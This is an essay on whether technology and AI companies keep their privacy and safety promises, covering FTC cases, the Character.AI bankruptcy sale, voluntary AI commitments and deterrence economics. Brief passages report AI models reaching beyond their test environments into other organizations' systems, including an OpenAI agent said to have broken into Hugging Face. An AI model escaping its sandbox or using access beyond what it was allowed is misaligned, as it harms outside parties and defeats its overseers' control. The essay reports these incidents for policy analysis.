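An order to destroy a model can also cost a company far more than it gained by breaking its promise. Suppose a company saves $10 million by training a model on photos it promised to delete, instead of licensing others. The rest of the work on the model costs $60 million. If the company has to destroy the model, it may have to spend the $60 million again, pay $10 million for lawful photos, and lose $15 million in sales while it rebuilds. These costs total $85 million, so the threat would deter the company if it saw more than about a 12% chance of such an order.

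But the penalty is much lighter if the company has a replacement ready. Paravision said that a model it had released in September 2020, four months before the settlement, used no Ever photos. A company also keeps any money it made from the old model and what its engineers learned from building it.

An order to delete a large language model may not be a credible threat. Chats that a company wrongly kept might make up a tiny part of the training data, and a regulator may hesitate to destroy a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars and that many innocent customers use. Companies can anticipate this hesitation, so deletion orders are probably a more serious threat to small companies with specialized models than to the largest AI developers.

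The FTC used the remedy again in 2022, when an order required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its Kurbo app to destroy models built with personal information from children under 13 (Jones, 2026, *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*). Like Everalbum's order, it came from a settlement, so it shows little about what a court would order against a company that fought the case.

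### Alexa and children's voices

Amazon told parents they could delete the recordings its voice assistant, Alexa, made of their children. When parents tried, the company deleted the files from some databases but kept them in others, according to the FTC. Amazon also kept children's recordings indefinitely unless a parent asked it to delete them.

Children's accents and speech patterns differ from adults', so the recordings gave Amazon "a valuable database for training the Alexa algorithm to understand children", as the FTC put it. The agency also alleged that Amazon discovered problems with its deletion of location data and repeatedly failed to fix them.

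In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay a $25 million civil penalty. The FTC could seek a penalty for a first violation because the case involved the children's online privacy law. Amazon denied breaking the law. In its response to the settlement, it said it had discussed its approach with the FTC before launching the children's service, and that parents could choose whether the company kept any recordings.

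The penalty equalled about seven hours of Amazon's 2023 profit, or 23 minutes of its revenue. According to the government's complaint, more than 800,000 children had their own Alexa profiles, which puts the penalty at no more than about $31 per child. Whether the penalty exceeded Amazon's gain depends on what the company would have paid for similar recordings made with parents' permission, and neither side published an estimate. Recruiting hundreds of thousands of children and recording them at home for months would surely have cost more than $31 each, but Amazon may have needed far fewer children to train Alexa.

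The order required Amazon to delete inactive child profiles, according to the Department of Justice. It also barred the company from using voice and location data to create or improve its products if users had asked for that data to be deleted, according to EPIC. But Amazon did not have to destroy the models it had already trained. On the day the FTC announced the Alexa case, it also announced a $5.8 million settlement with Ring, Amazon's doorbell camera company. That settlement was smaller but stricter in this respect, because Ring had to delete models built from videos it had reviewed unlawfully.

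### The FTC's warning about changed terms

A company can also change its promise before it trains on its users' data. In February 2024 FTC staff published a warning titled *AI (and other) Companies: Quietly Changing Your Terms of Service Could Be Unfair or Deceptive*. It was mainly about "surreptitious, retroactive amendment", in which a company starts using people's existing data for something new, such as AI training, and tells them only by editing its privacy policy.

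The warning relied partly on the 2004 case against Gateway Learning, which Chris Hoofnagle had cited against Facebook. Gateway rented out customers' information, then rewrote its privacy policy to allow this and applied the new policy to people who had signed up under the old one. It gave up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals. A more recent example was Vitagene, a genetic testing company that broadened its policy on sharing health data without telling existing customers. It paid $75,000 in 2023.

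The reasoning is that customers hand over their data on the terms they see at the time, and the company cannot change those terms later without asking them. Companies remain free to announce a change clearly and apply it only to data they collect afterwards, since such a change is neither surreptitious nor retroactive. The warning was only staff guidance, so ignoring it does not in itself lead to a fine.

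### Anthropic starts training on consumer chats

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had told consumers that it would not train on their chats by default. The exceptions included chats that users submitted as feedback and chats it flagged for safety review. On August 28, 2025, it announced that it would begin training on the chats and coding sessions of people with free and individual paid accounts, unless they opted out. If they allowed training, it would keep their data for up to five years instead of the usual 30 days. The change did not apply to business customers.

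Existing users saw a notice with a large "Accept" button and, below it, a smaller switch, already on, that allowed training on their chats. Anthropic first gave them until September 28 to choose, then extended the deadline to October 8. After that, they had to choose before they could keep using Claude. Users who later opted out could stop Anthropic from training on their future chats, but could not remove old chats from models it had already trained.

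Whether Anthropic broke its promise depends on the chat. It said it would not train on old chats that users never reopened, so it kept its promise for those. New chats fell under new terms that the company had announced and shown to each user. Under the standard that Jessica Rich of the FTC set for WhatsApp in 2014, letting people opt out was enough for data collected after a change in terms.

Old chats that users reopened are harder to classify. If someone described an illness in June 2025, relying on the earlier promise, and added one question in November, the whole conversation could become training data. Rich had asked for affirmative consent before a company changed how it used data it already held. Clicking "Accept" on a notice with the switch already on is fairly weak consent, though Anthropic told users that the change covered resumed chats. Its notice was also clearer than Google's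 notice of its 2016 DoubleClick change.

Anthropic was mostly open about replacing its promise. The FTC has not announced any charges over the change, although in 2026 it subpoenaed the company as part of a wider consumer protection inquiry.

For users, breaking a promise and replacing it may differ little in practice. A company can attract customers by promising not to train on their chats, then drop the promise once it has grown and the data has become more valuable. In the earlier formula, the expected fine for changing a promise openly is close to zero, so the only deterrent left is the loss of reputation. That loss depends on whether dissatisfied users have a better alternative. By 2025 ChatGPT also trained on consumers' chats unless they opted out, so switching from Claude to its largest competitor would have done little for their privacy.

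### A court overrides OpenAI's deletion practice

OpenAI told ChatGPT users that it would permanently remove deleted chats from its systems within 30 days, unless it had to keep them for legal or security reasons. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve all the output data it would otherwise delete. The New York Times was suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and the newspaper and other publishers had argued that deleted chats might show people using ChatGPT to get around paywalls.

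The order covered free users, most individual subscribers and many software developers. It excluded OpenAI's enterprise and education customers, as well as developers whose agreements meant the company never stored their data. Some users tried to intervene to protect their privacy, but Wang refused to let them. OpenAI called the order an overreach and appealed to District Judge Sidney Stein, who upheld it in June.

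The two sides later agreed to end the requirement, and Wang approved this in October 2025. OpenAI could resume deleting chats from September 26 onwards, except those from certain accounts the publishers had identified. It still had to keep what it had already saved under the order. In a separate dispute, Wang ordered the company to give the publishers 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. Stein upheld that order in January 2026.

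OpenAI did not break its promise, since its policy allowed for legal obligations. But many users probably understood "delete" to mean that nobody could retrieve the chat after a month. No fine could have prevented OpenAI from keeping the chats, because a court had ordered it to. Developers who had arranged for OpenAI to store nothing were much better protected, because OpenAI had none of their data to preserve.

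### What happens when the company is sold

Character.AI let people chat with invented characters, including some that posed as therapists and doctors. On October 12, 2026, it filed for bankruptcy in Delaware, seeking to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Those assets included the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, more than 2.1 million of which belonged to minors, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026).

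Character.AI's privacy policy said, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration" (Constantin (2026), *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*). But the policy allowed a transfer of personal information if someone bought the company. The office of the US Trustee, which oversees bankruptcies for the Justice Department, called the policy "ambiguous" (Smalley (2026), *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*).

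Chatbots made some of the clearest promises. When asked whether conversations were private, one replied that it would not share anything "unless you give the okay". Jones quotes a therapist character that consumer groups had tested: "Anything you share here stays just between you and me. That's a promise." The defense Character.AI could offer, that nobody should take a fictional character's word for company policy, seems weaker when a user sincerely asks about privacy, because the company built the product that answered.

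### An older bankruptcy and the rule it produced

This problem goes back to 2000, when Toysmart, a failed online toy shop, tried to sell a customer list it had promised never to share. The FTC sued, and a Disney subsidiary that owned most of Toysmart eventually paid $50,000 to have the list destroyed.

In 2005, Congress amended the Bankruptcy Code to restrict sales of personal information by bankrupt companies whose privacy policies bar its transfer to outsiders. Such a company can sell the information only if the sale fits the policy or a judge approves it. Before approving a sale, the judge must give an independent privacy ombudsman a chance to advise the court and must find that nobody has shown the sale would break other laws.

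The rule depends on the policy in force on the day the company files for bankruptcy, so a struggling company has a reason to loosen its policy first. Character.AI updated its policy on July 1, while it was "actively seeking to sell its assets", according to the US Trustee's office. The office asked the company to show whether earlier versions had mentioned a sale, and how it had told users about any changes. If the permission was new, applying it to older chats would look much like the retroactive amendments the FTC had warned about. The Trustee appointed an ombudsman, Lucy Thomson, on November 18.

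### The buyer's terms and the states' objection

In October, 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for anyone acquiring Character.AI and its users' data. The template contract the company filed on November 5 contained none of them, according to *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026).

The company's opening bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, offered $10 million. The LLC had been registered the day before the company selected it. The company first asked to keep the bidder's financial sponsor confidential, then disclosed that it was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

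The contract, signed on November 16, included statements by Character.AI about users' consent and the protection of minors, but these expired when the sale closed, and the buyer accepted no privacy or safety rules after that. Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that the contract also required a court order letting the chats move "without requiring any further consent of any third parties".

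A coalition of 42 attorneys general objected, arguing that state law barred the sale of users' personal information, particularly chats that people had written as minors or that contained sensitive details. They asked the court to reject the terms or at least exclude this material (Hong, 2026, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*). They also worried about resale and the lack of any duty to honor deletion requests, a point Duncan (2026) stresses in *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*.

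Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, disagreed, telling Smalley that a new owner would be bound by the old policy unless users agreed to a change. The contract seems to have been written to avoid that, by requiring that the court impose no obligations the buyer had not accepted. Which view is right will depend largely on the wording of the judge's order.

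The states had a precedent in the 2025 bankruptcy of the genetic testing company 23andMe. A nonprofit led by 23andMe's co-founder bought the business for $305 million and agreed to follow the existing privacy policies. A bankruptcy sale can therefore include such a commitment and still attract a buyer.

### The winning bid

Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of over $32 million in cash and other consideration, according to the company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The cash portion was $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney is separately paying $20 million for a license to some of the technology and for certain legal claims.

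The new owner will receive adult users' chats so that those users can keep using their accounts, but it will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. The attorneys general had asked for this exclusion and probably deserve some credit for it. Even without the minors' accounts, the price rose well above the original $10 million.

The cash comes to about $1.30 for each of the roughly 19 million remaining US accounts, and it also covers the app, the brand and the AI models. Many people would probably pay more than that to keep their most private conversations from a stranger, but they had no way to bid in the auction.

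The exclusion may not fully protect minors either. Some will have given a false age, and the sale includes Character.AI's models, which the company has said it trains on users' interactions. Jones points out that deleting a child's chats does not remove what a model learned from them, and that someone can sometimes recover personal details from a model. The attorneys general had also asked the judge to exclude models trained on sensitive data, citing the FTC's deletion orders. According to their filings, Character.AI told the buyer that it had records of where each model's transferred training data came from, which should make it easier to identify the affected models.

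Fines are of little use at this stage. A bankrupt company can pay only what it has left, and any penalty would compete with the claims of its other creditors, who may include families suing over their children's deaths. Even an enormous penalty would not discourage a company that already expects to fail from selling its users' data. The court can still protect users by restricting what the buyer may do. Judge Brendan Shannon is due to consider the sale on December 7 and 8, and the company hopes to complete it by the end of the month.

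## 2023 to 2026: AI companies' safety commitments

AI developers have also made safety promises, such as testing their models for dangerous abilities and protecting them from theft. These promises can be even harder to check than those about user data. A researcher could find Google's cookies in his own browser, but most safety work happens inside the company.

### The White House and Seoul commitments

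In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, agreed to eight voluntary commitments with the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They undertook to:

1. have staff and outsiders try to make a model misbehave before its release, which is known as red-teaming
2. share information about risks with other companies and governments
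3. protect unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run it
4. reward outsiders who report flaws
5. help people recognize AI-generated audio and images
6. report publicly on their models' abilities, limits and safety tests
7. research risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy
8. support the use of AI on problems such as climate change and cancer

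The companies said they would follow these commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. Nobody had the job of monitoring compliance, and there was no penalty for breaking the commitments.

The July version covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company that stayed slightly behind its competitors could have argued that none of its models were covered. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best existing model.

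In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed a second set of commitments. Many had also signed the first, and the new signatories included xAI, France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu.ai. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to explain what level of severe risk the company would consider intolerable and how it would keep its models' risks below that level. If it could not do so, the company agreed not to develop or release the model.

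The Seoul commitments were easier to check in one respect, because anyone could see whether a company had published a framework by the deadline. But each company set its own limits, much as Facebook had written the privacy controls that PwC assessed.

### Scoring the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies that had signed the commitments. It split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the White House text. For example, the commitment on model weights became three indicators: a secure environment for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which employees have access.

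A company got a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had met the indicator. Two of the researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs, then settled disagreements with their colleagues. They had disagreed on 117, about a quarter, partly because the commitments were so vague.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff.

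| Commitment | Average score | Companies at zero |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 35% | 6 |
| Information sharing | 53% | 0 |
| Protection of model weights | 17% or 23% | 11 or 10 |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 34% | 8 |
| Identifying AI-generated content | 92% | 1 |
| Public reporting | 64% | 0 |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | 0 |
| Major problems | 35% | 5 |

The study gives two sets of figures for protection of model weights, which comes last in both. The abstract gives an average of 17%, with 11 companies at zero. The detailed scores give the data company Palantir full marks, which raises the average to 23% and leaves 10 companies at zero.

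The highest average is misleading because half the companies made no models that produced audio or images, so they got full marks for identifying such content without doing anything. The other eight averaged 84%, which was still higher than the average for any other commitment.

Some points were also easy to earn. Meta got one for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organizations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step because the White House had not defined what "protecting children" required.

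### Why a zero does not prove a broken promise

The scores measure what companies published, which may differ from what they did. Only the sixth commitment required public reporting. A company could guard its model weights closely, say nothing about it and score zero without breaking any promise.

Companies also have a good reason to keep some security measures secret, since the details could help a thief. But this doesn't fully explain the low scores, because at least one company had published enough to earn each of the three points. Secrecy is a weaker excuse for the commitment to reward people who report flaws, because outsiders have to know about the reward for it to encourage them to look.

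A high score doesn't prove that a company kept its promises either, because the researchers relied on companies' own documents and could not inspect the work behind them. They did reject some claims. Salesforce, for example, got no points for its programme that rewards people for reporting security flaws, because it did not specify that the programme covered its AI systems.

The study also can't show whether the commitments changed anything. If a company already did 20 of the 30 things before signing and did 22 afterwards, it would score 73%, but signing could account for at most two of the 22. Every company in the study had reported what its main model could do, which helps sell the model even without a commitment to the White House. OpenAI had published a report on GPT-4's risks, including the results of outside red-teaming, four months before it signed.

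The first seven companies to sign averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that joined in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' existing practices were already closer to the commitments. To measure the effect of signing, researchers would need to know what these companies did before July 2023 or compare them with similar companies that never signed.

The clearest sign of action is in information sharing, where OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, test their models directly. They were the only two companies to receive the point for sharing information with the government.

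### The election accord

In February 2024, at a security conference in Munich, 27 AI companies and social media platforms signed an accord on deceptive AI content in elections. Their eight pledges included detecting and labeling such content, working with outside experts and being open with the public about their efforts.

The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, reviewed the results a year later in *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025). Companies could choose to report their progress in reply to a letter from Senator Mark Warner, on the accord's website, and in answer to the center's questions. About 85% gave Warner some information, but fewer than half reported on the website or replied to the center. Companies may have been readier to answer Warner because a senator can call hearings and propose laws.

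Only six companies responded all three times: ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok. On average, the submitted reports covered about two-thirds of the pledges.

The quality of the reports also varied. Google described specific spending, including €25 million for a fund that supports fact-checkers. X told Warner that its "safety teams remain alert to any attempt to manipulate the platform" but didn't explain what they were doing about AI-generated content. Stability AI, which makes image generators, said it belonged to an industry group but didn't say what it had contributed.

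A company's silence counts against it more here than in the White House study, because the companies had promised to be open with the public, though a company might have published its policies elsewhere. The Brennan Center accepted every claim it received without checking it, since the accord gave outsiders no right to audit the companies and set no common measure of progress. Its review therefore can't show how much deceptive content the companies stopped.

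### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Individual promises can be easier to judge than a whole set. In the sixth White House commitment, companies promised to publish a report on each significant new model they released. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, on March 25, 2025, without a report. It published a short one on April 16.

Google said that the March release was experimental, that it had tested the model for safety, and that it would publish a report when the model became generally available. In an open letter in August, 60 British politicians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was meeting its public commitments.

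Google's defense that the release was "experimental" depends on what counts as a release. Paying subscribers could use the model from the first day, and Google opened it to free users within the week. A report on a model's dangers is most useful to the public before or when people start using it, so the "experimental" label seems a weak reason for the delay. But the commitment set no deadline in days, and Google did publish a report, so it is fairer to say that Google was late than that it abandoned the promise.

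### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic weakened a more important promise. In a policy published in September 2023, the company promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up with them. In February 2026, it replaced this with a narrower promise to delay development under certain conditions, which depended partly on whether Anthropic was ahead of its competitors.

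Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping would not help anyone if competitors carried on. The company argued that a pause by a careful developer could even make the world less safe, because less careful ones would then set the pace.

This is a serious argument, but Anthropic already had competitors when it made the original promise in 2023. It had hoped that other developers would adopt similar limits and that governments would turn them into law, but this mostly had not happened by 2026. The promise therefore seems to have been conditional on what others did, and the public learned how much that condition mattered only when Anthropic changed the policy.

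Anthropic announced the change, as it had when it began training on consumers' chats. Continuing to train models after withdrawing the old pledge did not break it. But a promise to stop training is most valuable when stopping is expensive, and a company that can rewrite the promise first may never have to stop.

### Outside evaluators at Anthropic

Seven months later, in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He also committed the company to giving outside evaluators permanent access to its safety practices, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic has so far kept this promise.

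Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had "begun working with embedded evaluators" by the end of November. He explained the promise as part of his "race to the top" strategy. He expects competitors to copy a responsible practice if it helps one company attract talented staff or customers.

The evidence that Anthropic kept this promise comes from Anthropic itself, and starting the work does not show that the access will be permanent. Still, the company acted within three months, though no law required it to. Amodei wants Congress to require all developers of the most advanced models to give evaluators roughly the same access as employees. The evaluators would judge whether the safety controls were adequate and verify that they worked as described. PwC's assessments of Google and Facebook fell well short of that standard.

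### The accord of September 2026

On September 29, 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had recently disclosed that their models had reached beyond their test environments, in some cases into other organizations' systems.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. A company should monitor its models' abilities and behavior during training and use, and an internal team should check that the monitoring works. An independent outside auditor should assess the controls, and a committee of independent directors should receive all the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

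The accord specifies more clearly than the 2023 commitments who should check a company's work. But the auditors report to the company's own board, so the public will probably still depend on what the company chooses to publish. The accord also creates no new regulatory requirements. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

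### Delayed training and a 14-day wait

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced further voluntary steps, two of which have dates or durations that someone could check.

Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage that gives the main reasons as better security for the model's weights and better alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as its developers intend. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had scored 67% for protecting model weights in the White House study, well above average, but by its own account its security was not yet good enough for the next model.

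Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days after training each model "that advances the frontier of capabilities" before using it for research to make future models more capable. The wait is meant to slow a process in which AI systems build ever better AI systems with little human control. Amodei proposed that the law require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

Critics thought these steps were too small. The mathematician Olle Häggström supposed that AI was six generations of models away from escaping human control. A 14-day wait for each would then add up to

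6 × 14 = 84 days

Häggström (2026) argued in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that a company on such a path should stop altogether, whatever its competitors do.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also wants a longer slowdown but saw more value in the wait. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated that Anthropic keeping up the 14-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. The six-week training delay would set back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research would continue. These are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty, and Lifland thought the second estimate was slightly too low.

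Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland could both be right, because he was describing how much the delay hurts Anthropic, while Lifland was estimating how much time it gains for everyone else.

The training delay is the easier of the two promises to check. If Anthropic starts pretraining the model before January, it will have broken its promise, and an evaluator with an employee's access could probably find out. Judging whether the company had used the time to improve security and alignment enough would be harder, because Amodei gave no public measure of either.

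The 14-day wait leaves more room for argument. Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier, and it may not always be obvious when training has finished or whether research is meant to improve capabilities. Anthropic also adopted the wait "as an experiment", so it could end the wait without breaking a promise. Its first chance to apply the wait will come when it finishes training its next frontier model.

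## Whether the privacy record predicts AI companies' conduct

Soon after the first seven companies made their White House commitments in July 2023, critics compared these pledges with the technology industry's earlier promises. In *How to Avoid Repeating the Self-Regulatory Fallacy with AI*, Griffin (2023), a policy executive at Mozilla, pointed to decades of companies ignoring rules they had written for themselves. Griffin called the promise of AI safety "nothing more than a handshake agreement" without penalties or a watchdog.

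With the privacy cases as evidence, the argument runs as follows:

1. Technology companies broke their privacy promises when it paid to do so.
2. The penalties were too small, or came too late, to prevent this.
3. AI developers have similar reasons to break their promises.
4. AI developers' promises therefore need strong legal penalties behind them.

In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Wildeford defends voluntary commitments as a first step. He wrote during the Paris AI summit of February 2025, as several companies were publishing safety frameworks. He argues that good rules are hard to write in advance for a technology whose dangers nobody understands well, and that voluntary practice shows what works before a legislature makes it compulsory. Airlines, for example, adopted safety standards through industry associations, and federal regulators later built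 on them.

Commitments can also matter in court without any new law. In negligence cases, courts often look at what similar companies do, so a precaution that most developers take can become the standard for judging the rest.

Wildeford does not think voluntary commitments are enough, because companies can withdraw from them at any time. He and Griffin disagree mainly about whether there is time to learn from these commitments first. His aviation example suggests there may not be, since by his own account that industry had decades to develop its standards.

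### What the privacy cases leave out

Most of the privacy cases became known because a regulator, journalist or researcher found a broken promise. Companies that kept their word rarely made the news, so the cases show that large companies sometimes break promises, but not how often.

To see how little the number of cases reveals, suppose 10,000 companies made privacy promises between 1997 and early 2014, when the FTC reached about 170 privacy settlements. Call the share of companies that broke a promise *b*, and the chance that the FTC caught such a company and settled with it *d*. Then

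10,000 × *b* × *d* = 170, so *b* × *d* = 0.017

If the FTC caught every offender, only 1.7% of the companies broke a promise. If it caught one in twenty, 34% did.

The record looks worse for the largest companies. The FTC accused Google, Facebook and Twitter of deceiving users, then accused each of violating the resulting order. But each company made many promises, so even these repeated accusations do not show what share it broke.

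The cases only partly support the claim that companies broke promises because it was profitable. Facebook planned to consider developers' advertising spending when deciding who kept access to data, which looks like a commercial calculation. Google's Street View recordings look more like carelessness, and the company seems to have gained almost nothing from them. The prospect of a large penalty could still have helped by giving managers a reason to read the document that described what the cars would collect.

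### Would larger penalties have worked?

A penalty that failed to stop one company may have deterred others, but outsiders can rarely see when that happens. Twitter disclosed its misuse of security phone numbers three months after the FTC charged Facebook with the same practice. Other companies may have fixed similar problems without disclosing them.

The record also contains few large penalties. Most first violations carried no federal fine, and Meta plans to appeal the $25 billion penalty that a New Mexico judge imposed in October 2026 over Facebook's statements about data and content. The cases are therefore better evidence that weak penalties fail than that strong ones succeed. The best hint that stronger laws work is that Everalbum asked for consent to face recognition only in places with biometric laws.

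### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

A better test of voluntary promises would compare companies that made them with companies that did not, including those never caught misbehaving. Researchers have done this for the chemical industry.

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association later set up Responsible Care, a program whose members promised to follow codes on pollution, plant safety and openness with their neighbors. In its early years the program had no outside verification and no explicit penalties for members that fell short.

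King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. They used the toxic emissions that American plants had to report to the government, weighted the chemicals by toxicity, and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join. After the programme began, members improved no faster than non-members, and some estimates suggest they improved more slowly.

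The comparison group matters because emissions were falling across the industry. A member could have truthfully reported progress every year, and the public might have credited the programme. Similarly, the scores for AI companies' White House commitments don't show whether the commitments changed the companies' conduct.

In later research, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) estimated that membership raised plants' toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%, but in a separate study they found that it cut accidents by roughly two-thirds. One possible reason for the difference is that an explosion destroys a company's own plant and may kill its staff, whereas much of the harm from pollution falls on other people.

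If that explanation is right, AI developers should be more reliable about promises that also protect themselves, such as guarding their models from thieves, than about promises to delay a profitable product for the public's sake. Responsible Care therefore supports the worry about voluntary promises, but not for every kind of promise. It also can't show how large a penalty needs to be, because the programme had no penalties. Even the threat of expulsion might have changed how members behaved.

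### Reputation and staff pressure

AI developers may have more to lose from a broken promise than Facebook did. Someone who left Facebook lost touch with friends there, but a business can often move its work from one AI model to another. Wildeford argues that public commitments put a company's reputation at stake, as long as people and governments pay attention.

Employees can also press a company to make a promise, but Google's staff did not have enough influence to make one last. After they protested in 2018 against Project Maven, a military AI contract, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. In 2021, however, it took on Project Nimbus, part of a $1.2 billion contract with Israel, and it later fired employees who protested against the project. In 2025 Google dropped the promise altogether, citing competition and the geopolitical situation.

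### Detection and speed

Some AI safety failures are easy to notice because they have victims, as when an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment in 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A skipped safety test is harder to notice, because outsiders may see only a published report that describes the testing vaguely. This low chance of discovery makes any fixed penalty a weaker deterrent.

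The gain from breaking a promise may also be larger than it was for privacy. Wildeford describes the competition between developers as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by cutting corners even though all would be better off if nobody did. Suppose two developers have promised three months of safety tests, and their profits depend on who keeps the promise:

| | Other company tests | Other company skips |
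|---|---|---|
| Your company tests | $10 billion | $5 billion |
| Your company skips | $14 billion | $8 billion |

Each company earns more by skipping the tests, whatever the other does, so both skip them and earn $8 billion each instead of the $10 billion each would earn if both ran them. An expected penalty of more than $4 billion for skipping the tests would remove the incentive to skip them. It would also help a company that wants to be careful, because that company could count on its competitor facing the same penalty.

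Anthropic's reason for weakening its pledge to pause is consistent with this. The company said that pausing alone would not help if others carried on. The case for penalties is therefore stronger for AI than for privacy, at least if the penalties cover every serious competitor. A law that applies to only some developers could leave the careful ones further behind.

### Harms larger than the company

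Some harms from AI could be too large for any company to pay for. A company can't lose more than it owns, so it has too little reason to prevent harm beyond that amount (Shavell 1986, *The Judgment Proof Problem*).

Suppose a developer worth $500 billion has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in damage, and could remove that risk by spending $2 billion. The expected damage is

0.001 × $10 trillion = $10 billion

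so the precaution is well worth its cost to society. But the developer can lose at most $500 billion, which makes its own expected loss only

0.001 × $500 billion = $0.5 billion

A developer that cared only about profit would save the $2 billion and accept the risk. Raising the fine for causing the disaster would make no difference, because the company would already be bankrupt.

Penalties for breaking a promise can partly avoid this problem, because a regulator can impose them before anything goes wrong. The fine then has to outweigh what the company saved, not the damage it might have caused. If the developer in the example thought it had a 25% chance of getting caught without the precaution, a fine of more than $8 billion would deter it, and it could afford that. But someone has to discover the missing precaution in time, so for the worst harms, inspection matters at least as much as the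 size of the fine. The privacy record is a poor guide to such harms, because even the worst privacy cases left the companies able to pay and most victims able to carry on with their lives.

### Can a promise to the White House deceive consumers?

The White House commitments contained no penalties, but within days lawyers were arguing that the FTC could enforce them. *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* (2023) makes this argument in the most detail. Senior officials of each company affirmed the commitments in public, and at least some of the companies repeated them on their websites. Section 5 of the FTC Act also covers promises to follow a voluntary code, and the FTC had already brought many cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow a programme for transferring Europeans' data to the United States.

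*White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, a briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, takes the same view more cautiously, saying that a company that broke the commitments "could" face an FTC case.

The main difficulty is that Section 5 covers deception only if it is likely to affect what a consumer chooses or does. A parent choosing a chatbot may well care whether the company tested it for harmful advice, but few people would choose one because of how the company guards an unreleased model against theft. The FTC presumes that express claims matter to consumers, which would help it with statements on a company's website. It would find it much harder to bring a case over a promise that a company made only to officials and never advertised.

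Some of the commitments would also be hard to enforce because they use vague terms such as "prioritizing", though others, such as the promise to report what a model can and can't do, are specific enough to test. Even if the FTC won, it could not fine a company for a first violation. Google and Meta are already under FTC orders, but those orders mainly concern users' information, so breaking a promise about dangerous capabilities would probably not violate them.

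### California makes companies follow their own frameworks

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) avoids the question of whether consumers relied on a safety promise. It took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025). Its strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations.

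*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) requires these developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The law defines such a risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Developers must not make materially false or misleading statements about these risks or about whether they are following their frameworks. A false statement is not a violation if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time.

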